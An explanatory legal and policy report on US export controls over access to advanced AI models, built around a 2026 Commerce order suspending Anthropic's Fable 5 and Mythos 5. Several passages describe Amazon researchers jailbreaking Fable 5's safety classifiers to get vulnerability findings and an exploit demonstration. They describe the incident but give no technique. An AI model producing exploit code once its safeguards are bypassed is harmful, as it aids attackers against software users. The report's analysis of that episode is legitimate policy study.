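# US Export Controls on Access to Advanced AI Models: Prohibition, Licensing and the Missing Safe Harbour

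## What do US export controls cover, and what forms can permission take?

US export controls require the federal government's prior consent before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can leave the country or be transferred to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" items such as machine tools, chemicals, lasers and computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 Commerce applied the same powers to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already running as an online service. Anthropic then needed a licence before any foreigner could use them. It switched both models off for everyone. The government later eased the order, then lifted it 18 days after issuing it.

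The episode raised the question of how US developers in Anthropic's position can lawfully give people from other countries access to an advanced model, and how sure they can be that this access will stay lawful. Export lawyers use fairly exact terms for this, and the arguments are hard to follow without them.

### Control by list, by end use and by letter

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Act gives the President broad authority over dual-use exports and, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. BIS exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and amends. Among other departments, State licenses arms exports, Treasury runs sanctions, and Defense helps to judge applications to BIS.

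An exporter must first determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which means only that it falls within BIS's jurisdiction. Most items do, because BIS's *Part 734* covers everything physically in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 per cent, but 10 per cent for a few destinations), and some foreign products made with US technology. An "item" can be a commodity, software or "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

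Even where US export jurisdiction applies, BIS's *Part 736* allows a person to proceed without permission unless a rule specifically requires a licence. Most such rules work in one of two ways.

Under list control, the nature of the item triggers the licence requirement. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, the number BIS created for AI model weights in January 2025, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, according to the definitions in BIS's *Part 772*. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule behind that entry. The exporter finds the item's ECCN, notes the reason for control, and checks a country chart to see whether that reason requires a licence for the destination. Items that are subject to the EAR but not listed are labelled EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence.

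End-use and end-user controls depend instead on the recipient and the purpose. One example is section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which Commerce later cited in the Anthropic order. It applies to any item subject to the EAR. A US supplier needs a licence to send even printer paper if it knows the paper is going to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

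Section 744.22 also has a clause, common in the end-use rules, that lets BIS impose a licence requirement on certain transactions by notifying the exporter. BIS does this when it concludes that the transactions carry an unacceptable risk of contributing to a forbidden end use. Lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter, though under the camera rules of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a named senior official may give it orally and follow up in writing within two working days. The notice takes effect at once, so if goods are already on their way when it arrives, BIS requires the exporter to stop until it has a licence.

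BIS does not have to consult the public before it sends a letter. ECRA's *Administrative procedure* section exempts most export control functions from the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. An older export statute had a similar exemption. In 1991 ACUS, the federal advisory body on agency procedure, explained that this exemption let BIS's predecessors make rules without notice and comment, and made their licensing decisions final and unreviewable. Letters are also usually confidential, so a competitor with a near-identical product may not know that one exists.

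BIS had used such letters before June 2026, mainly for hardware. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions letters that blocked sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, typically about dealings with specific counterparties, and they often foreshadow a public rule. The Anthropic letter was the same instrument, but it covered every foreign person in the world.

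### Exports that never cross a border

The simplest kind of export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including by email. A reexport moves a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, as when a factory in Malaysia sells a controlled machine to another factory there.

If a US company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Congress included this rule in ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. BIS's definition of a release includes letting a foreign person inspect something in a way that reveals the technology, as well as spoken or written exchanges, so a laboratory tour or a conversation at a whiteboard can qualify. BIS excludes object code,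 the machine-readable form of a program that a computer runs. It treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in India who has since become Canadian counts as Canadian.

The controls depend partly on who counts as a foreign person. Under BIS's rules, the term covers any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. Someone on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person even after working in California for nine years. Foreign governments, international organisations and companies organised outside the United States are also foreign persons. A US citizen living in Berlin is not, but sending a controlled file to Berlin is still an export because the file leaves the country.

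### Holding a model and using one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, which are essentially a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. Giving the weights to a foreign company therefore looks much like any other technology export, because the company then has the technology itself and the developer cannot take it back.

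Nearly all customers of the leading US companies get hosted access instead. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The provider can filter requests and close the account.

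Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls. A control on weights alone would barely affect customers, but it would affect the developer's foreign staff, because giving a researcher on a work visa access to the weights could be a deemed export. Hosted access is a much weaker fit, and whether it counts as an export is disputed.

A government might still want to control hosted access because of two techniques, jailbreaking and distillation. Jailbreaking bypasses a model's safety controls, for instance to get help with a cyberattack that the model would normally refuse to give. Distillation means asking one model a huge number of questions and training another on the answers, which lets a rival copy some of the first model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

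### What a mistake costs

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, Commerce can fine a violator up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed sum to $374,474, according to BIS's *Penalties*. That figure has not changed since January 2025 because a lapse in government funding left the White House budget office without the price data for a new adjustment, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. If every session by an unlicensed foreign user counted as a violation, an online service could incur a very large liability within hours.

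Commerce can also revoke a company's licences or take away its right to export. It must offer a hearing before imposing any of these civil penalties, but it can suspend export privileges for up to 180 days through a temporary denial order without hearing the company first. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful, and the maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

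Much civil liability under the EAR requires no fault. BIS's *Part 764* lists doing something that the EAR prohibit as a violation, without mentioning what the exporter knew. So a company that ships a listed item without the necessary licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake about the item's ECCN. Failing to keep required records is also a violation regardless of fault. But evasion requires intent, dealing in an item that somebody else exported illegally requires knowledge of the violation, and the general ban on supplying forbidden end users covers only those who do so "knowingly".

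BIS, however, defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A company that has received an "is informed" letter can hardly claim ignorance of the risk, because BIS has described it to the company in writing.

### Seven forms of permission

An exporter facing a control wants to know, when it is ready to act, whether the transaction is lawful and will stay lawful. The table lists the exporter's possible positions from least to most certain.

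| Form | Who decides | When | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | BIS | In advance | The exporter, who loses the business even if the ban is a mistake |
| Licence with a presumption of denial | BIS, with other departments | After an application | The exporter, who must overcome the presumption |
| Case-by-case licence | BIS, with other departments | After an application | Shared: the exporter answers for its facts, the government for its judgement |
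| Licence with a presumption of approval | BIS, with other departments | After an application | Shared in the same way, with refusal unlikely |
| Licence exception | The exporter, applying BIS's published conditions | Immediately | The exporter, if it fails to meet a condition |
| Exclusion from the rule | The exporter, reading the rules on scope | Immediately | The exporter, if it misreads them |
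| Safe harbour | BIS sets the conditions; the exporter shows that it met them | Conditions in advance, proof if challenged | The government, for harm that occurs despite compliance |

The EAR contain few outright bans, because almost every prohibition applies only "without a licence". A denial order against a particular company or person comes closest to a ban. No licence exception overrides it, and BIS authorises the dealings it prohibits only in exceptional cases. A licence requirement can also amount to a ban when nobody can expect to get a licence. A presumption of denial comes close to that, and BIS applies one to every application under section 744.22, including those that follow an "is informed" letter.

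The three kinds of licence share one procedure but differ in the reviewers' starting presumption. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must persuade reviewers not to refuse. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers need a reason to refuse, and in case-by-case review they start with neither presumption. BIS's *Part 750* gives BIS nine days to sort an application and then gives the departments it consults, chiefly Defense, Energy and State, 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. Disputes go through interagency committees and can end with the President. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant, checking the foreign recipient or seeking assurances from another government.

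If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it gives the applicant its reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and 20 days to respond. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. A false statement voids it from the start, and BIS can revoke it without notice. I suspect these terms suit a shipment of machine parts much better than a service with millions of customers, who are hard to describe individually.

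A licence exception lets an exporter who meets conditions published by BIS ship the same day, without telling anyone in advance. Exceptions generally lift only the prohibitions based on the control list and on US content or technology in foreign-made goods. They do not lift end-use controls unless the particular rule allows it, and section 744.22 allows only one exception, for certain US government shipments. An "is informed" letter can therefore immediately stop a trade that a company has run under an exception for years.

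An exclusion gives firmer protection, because the letters apply only to items subject to the EAR. BIS excludes published information and software, the results of fundamental research, and what universities teach in catalogue courses, among other things. It also doesn't count some activities as exports, such as storing unclassified technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption, provided that nobody deliberately stores it in certain restricted countries. An exporter in doubt about an item can ask BIS for a classification, due in 14 days, or an advisory opinion, due in 30. However, BIS's scope rules forbid anyone to rely on either as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR, so they offer little assurance about whether an exclusion applies.

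A safe harbour would go further and protect a company that took the prescribed precautions even if something then went wrong. The EAR have no general rule of this kind. BIS treats voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation, only as a mitigating factor. The enforcement office decides how much weight to give it, and disclosure neither prevents a referral for prosecution nor creates enforceable rights. A safe harbour that protected only against fines would have done little for Anthropic in June 2026, when the immediate problem was an order to stop.

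### One drawing and a Canadian engineer

Suppose a firm in Ohio wants to email the design of a controlled pump to an engineer in Toronto. Sending it is an export because the design is technology and the email leaves the country. Showing the design to the same engineer in the Ohio office would be a deemed export to Canada if the engineer were there on a work visa, but would not be an export if the engineer had a green card. Many controlled items can go to Canada without a licence, but in this example the design needs one.

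If the firm is under a denial order, it may not send the email without exceptional permission from BIS. If BIS has warned the firm by letter that the engineer's employer may be passing designs to Russian military intelligence, the firm can apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. Without such a warning, it might face a case-by-case review and wait up to three months, or longer if the review period is paused. Under a presumption of approval, the firm would face the same paperwork but have a much better chance of getting the licence.

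With a licence exception, the firm could check the conditions and send the design the same day. If it had already published the design in an open journal, the exclusion for published information would apply and there would be no conditions to check. Encrypting the email would not remove the need for authorisation, because knowingly giving the engineer the password to a controlled design requires the same authorisation as sending the design itself.

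If the exception depends on who employs the engineer, and the engineer lied about their employer, the firm has exported without a licence. Because it did not know, it should not face a criminal charge, but it could still face a civil fine, and its best option is to report itself and hope for leniency. Under a safe harbour that required an identity check, written confirmation from the employer and a search of the government's lists, the firm could avoid the fine by producing records of those checks.

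## What did the Commerce Department order in June 2026, and how was the order lifted?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters in June 2026. He imposed a licence requirement in the first, dated June 12, relaxed it in the second, dated June 26, and withdrew it in the third, dated June 30. At the time, Anthropic had no list of prescribed checks that it could follow and later produce in its defence. Most of what the public knows about the letters comes from journalists who saw copies and from Anthropic's statements.

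### The launch and the bypass

Press reports use the name Mythos for two models. Anthropic gave the earlier one, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies and institutions in April. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic thought wider distribution too risky because of the model's skill at finding security flaws in software. The recipients belonged to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and repairing such flaws before attackers could use them. About 200 firms had access by early June.

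Anthropic released the later model, Mythos 5, on June 9, together with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic added classifiers to it, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block what look like requests for help with hacking.

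Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy had first mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and he stressed to Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

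The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models. The two sides had also quarrelled over Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

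### The letter of June 12

On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic recalled a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction and told him a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

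*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter's central passage. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", meaning approval for a specific transaction, before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located". It expressly included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

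Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence through BIS's online portal and said the requirement would remain in force until BIS revised or rescinded it by letter, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. He cited section 744.22 of the EAR and ECRA's provision on emerging technologies as his legal authority, a basis that export lawyers dispute. An application was unlikely to succeed because section 744.22 carries a presumption of denial.

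Accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reported that the letter cited officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be accurate, because he named the risk that the regulation requires BIS to find but not the facts that led him to find it.

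By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off every customer, Americans included. The letter did not bar US citizens or green-card holders, but it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lutnick seems to have expected this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of the same call, in which Lutnick said, "That's the point." The order was formally a licence requirement for foreigners, but the official who signed it wanted the models withdrawn for everyone.

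Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. However, many business customers had built Anthropic's models into their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to search sales platforms and coding tools for connections to either suspended model, since a foreign employee might be using one indirectly.

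### A grave risk or a narrow flaw

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly Trump's "AI czar". In a June 13 post, Sacks wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). According to Sacks, the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly, and not because of the quarrel with the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

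Unnamed officials went further. One complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had been "begging them for hours", a remark that IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats.

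Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its June 12 statement, it described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it had seen as few, minor and already known. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company and its outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic added that probably no developer can stop every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over them would halt new releases across the industry. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained only a demand to take Fable 5 down.

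After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had not mentioned that demonstration on June 12, so its first description was a little too mild.

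Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people defending a system would ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

The dispute over severity is about what a user could obtain through the bypass. Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon actually obtained and is specific enough for others to repeat, but it cannot by itself prove that a more determined user would have got no further. The company maintains that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, while the officials who believe otherwise have produced no test results. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case.

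Anthropic's conduct on June 12 is harder to judge. Nobody disputes that officials asked it to withdraw the models and that it left them running until the letter came. Its executives spent part of that time arguing that the flaw was trivial, which officials could easily have heard as a refusal. There are also two accounts of the government's position on the launch from Anthropic's side. One source close to the company told Axios that it had given notice of the release several times and the government had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that it had explicit approval.

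The jailbreak also does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given that model fewer safeguards and restricted it to chosen partners, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards did not affect it. The earlier quarrel over the Glasswing list may be part of the explanation. An official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition with any repair. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

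### Two weeks of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan.

The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. According to a report quoted by thezvi, Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies but did not get one. An administration official called exempting any other country "completely illogical".

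The negotiations depended on tests by the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's office for evaluating AI models. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came intending to prove they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and asked for more. Agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

The main technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This fits the official's account only if CAISI thought well of the safeguards in general and still wanted this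 one gap closed.

### The letter of June 26

Lutnick addressed his second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, who had played a leading part in the talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter. Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, so he dropped the licence requirement for the entities named in an attachment (Annex A), their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Annex A covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

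Lutnick narrowed the licence requirement instead of granting licences, so supplying Mythos 5 to these users no longer needed one. Eligibility now depended on the employer. If two French engineers at competing companies had identical visas and jobs, only the one whose employer was listed could use the model.

Fable 5 stayed under the original order. It had more protection than Mythos 5, but almost anyone could open an account and use it, whereas Mythos 5 was going to organisations that the government had approved by name. Wingrove and Metz read the decision as a sign that officials remained wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits on it. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners with government approval.

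In passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the scope of the licence requirement "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of entities "at any time". A hospital or bank on Annex A could therefore lose the model for its foreign staff without having done anything wrong. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not otherwise explain what had changed his mind.

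### The letter of June 30

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in another letter seen by Reuters, whose report appears in The Jerusalem Post as *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model to anyone. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to "work diligently" with it on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models".

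Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. The order had been in effect for 18 days. Axios counts 20 days for the whole dispute, and Bove (2026) rounds it down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic described its own commitments more concretely. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, so that the agencies could run their own tests before a broad release. It said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response. It also offered dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic says some of this work is already under way and some is newly proposed.

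Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first measure. No such scale existed on June 12, so the company and the government had no shared way to settle whether the finding was serious.

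Commerce reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic fails to meet its undertakings or if circumstances change, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The second condition has no obvious limit, so Anthropic could receive another letter even if it kept every promise. The first condition is not much easier to apply, because nobody has defined how much cooperation counts as diligent. The government also kept some informal control. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for anyone, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which further Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get it.

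### What Commerce left unexplained

On June 18, with both models still offline, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that day that the government had given no official explanation for its action. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, 2026), the members asked twelve questions and requested a response by June 26. No written reply appears to be public.

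Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, came closest to answering when he testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs on July 14 (S&P Global, 2026). The table lists the twelve questions alongside what Kessler and other officials have disclosed.

| No. | What the four members asked | What officials have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was this an "is informed" notice under section 744.22(b), and on what other authority did Commerce rely? | Kessler discussed it as an "is informed" letter; Lutnick had also cited ECRA's emerging-technology provision |
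| 2 | Did Commerce follow ECRA's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies? | Kessler: there was no interagency review, and the law did not require one |
| 3 | What facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use? | Kessler cited an "evaluation of the risks" without giving the facts |
| 4 | Which tests supported the decision, and who took part? | Kessler pointed to CAISI as the body that makes assessments |
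| 5 | Do other public models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them to the same standard? | An unnamed official told Axios that other models fall short of Mythos; Commerce has released no comparison |
| 6 | When and how did the government first raise its concerns with Anthropic? | No official chronology; press accounts point to June 12 |
| 7 | Did it first ask for a voluntary pause or fix, and share its evidence? | Sacks says it asked for a fix or a withdrawal; Anthropic says it got no details |
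| 8–10 | What are the criteria for rescinding the order, restoring public access or granting a licence, and how long would each take? | No criteria and no timetable |
| 11 | Who decides whether access can return? | Lutnick wrote the letters; an official told Axios that agency heads approved Anthropic's changes |
| 12 | Will other developers get such letters, and will Commerce make a general rule with public comment? | Kessler expects more rules but described none |

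Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. If CAISI did complete such an evaluation before 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it had about a day to do so after Jassy spoke to Bessent, unless the work had begun earlier for other reasons. The government could settle the question by publishing even a summary of the evaluation.

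Commerce has also not published a way to appeal. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, and it chose to negotiate. A smaller developer that could not send a co-founder to Washington for days or interest the Treasury Secretary in its case might have waited much longer for the order to be lifted.

Kessler described the restrictions to the committee as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they do not follow the process in the President's executive order of June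 2.

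## Can a developer tell which of its users are foreign nationals?

A company that must immediately keep out every foreign person has to know which of its users are foreign persons. Anthropic did not know this, so it shut out all users on June 12.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called compliance "completely impossible", which was true on the first evening but less obviously true over the following 18 days. The order allowed Anthropic to readmit anyone who could prove that they were a citizen or green-card holder, and the company already had a contractor for checking identity documents. But proving someone's identity is quite a different task from proving that they are not a foreign person.

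### What an account reveals

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) lists what the company then collected from people who signed up: a name, an email address, a phone number and, from paying customers, payment details. The company also received technical data, including the device's time zone and an IP address from which it could estimate a location, but the policy does not list citizenship.

The network address is the most useful of these for locating a device, although a commercial VPN easily disguises it by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Even an accurate location does not establish a user's legal status. A German student in Boston on a student visa has a Boston network address but is a foreign person, while a US citizen who has moved to Berlin has a German address but is not a foreign person. R Street wrote, "You cannot geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco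 office." The legal test, though, is the engineer's status, not birthplace.

Payment details have the same weakness. The student in Boston can open an American bank account, and the American in Berlin probably pays with a German card. An email address at a US university or technology company shows that the user studies or works there, but many students and employees at these institutions are on temporary visas.

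Company registration is better evidence, though only of the company's nationality. A public register will show that a firm is French, but a Delaware firm may employ many engineers on work visas.

A provider could combine all these signals to make a good guess about where somebody lives, but it still could not tell a green card holder from a colleague on a work visa who shares the same office, network and employer. Guessing from names or languages would be worse, since it would mostly flag Americans with foreign ancestors.

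### Customers behind customers

Anthropic often has no direct relationship with the people who use its models. It sells them both directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) covers people who reach the models through cloud providers, authorised resellers or other companies' products.

Suppose a Texas company buys access to a Claude model through a cloud platform and uses it to build a scheduling tool for hospitals. A nurse on a work visa then opens the tool. The platform knows the Texas company, the Texas company knows the hospital, and the hospital knows the nurse. Anthropic may see only requests under the Texas company's credentials. To apply a nationality rule, it would have to rely on a chain of contracts requiring the hospital to check its staff, and trust the answers.

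Shared accounts make nationality hard to check even without intermediaries. If a dozen engineers use one API key, checking the passport of the one who opened the account doesn't establish the nationality of the other eleven. R Street adds that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

Business customers would also have had to sort their own staff by nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer warns that members of a multinational team who have access in the United States may not be allowed to share it with foreign colleagues. It mentions a lawsuit in which Legion, a legal technology company with offices in Canada, alleges that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly harmed its business. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised both developers and customers to consider internal controls based on AI users' nationality.

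Developers can at least vet the intermediaries that provide access to their models. OpenAI announced that from November 20, 2026 it would screen outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Screening helps a developer learn who resells its models, but the reseller would still have to identify the users.

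### Documents, declarations and employers' certificates

A US passport or green card settles the question for its genuine holder. A foreign passport is weaker evidence, because the holder may also have a green card, refugee status or US citizenship. A driver's licence usually doesn't help, because most states' licences do not show citizenship and foreigners on visas can get one, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out.

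Anthropic's existing check is meant to establish identity, so it accepts a passport, driver's licence or national identity card. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, asks the user to photograph the original document and sometimes to take a live selfie. This usually takes less than five minutes. Persona rejects documents without a photograph, so an American who has no passport could not prove citizenship with a birth certificate. A nationality check would need a shorter list of acceptable documents and another procedure for citizens who had none of them.

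On June 8, four days before the order, Anthropic published a privacy policy change that added a category called "Verification Data". A side-by-side comparison by ConductAtlas shows that the category covers an image of an identity document, the information on it (such as an ID number or date of birth), an image of the user's face and the result of the check. The policy does not name citizenship, but a passport states nationality, so the wording is probably broad enough to let Anthropic collect it. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated the policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, "presumably in an effort to comply", but the policy's dates and wording do not support this.

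The checks also had other origins. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would look for under-age users, and in April that it would work with Persona. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, denied that the requirement was connected with Fable or Mythos and said it applied to a "small subset of users". The change does not apply to Team or Enterprise plans or to the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, so it would not have reached most business customers.

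A much cheaper method is attestation, in which users declare that they are citizens, green-card holders or protected persons. It takes seconds and requires no document, but it stops only people who are honest or afraid of the consequences of lying. A provider that accepted a declaration from an account with strong signs of foreign use might also struggle to deny knowing of the risk.

Certification by an employer falls between the two. US employers must already check every new employee's right to work, so they have most of the necessary information. But export rules treat refugees like citizens, while the standard form groups them with workers on visas, so the employer would need to ask a separate question. This method also doesn't cover consumer accounts.

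Document checks impose the largest privacy burden. Matching a selfie to a passport produces a template of the user's facial geometry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent, and Facebook settled a class action under that law for $650 million in 2021. Persona holds the documents and selfies on Anthropic's behalf. The Next Web also reports a security incident in which about 2,500 files of Persona data were accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

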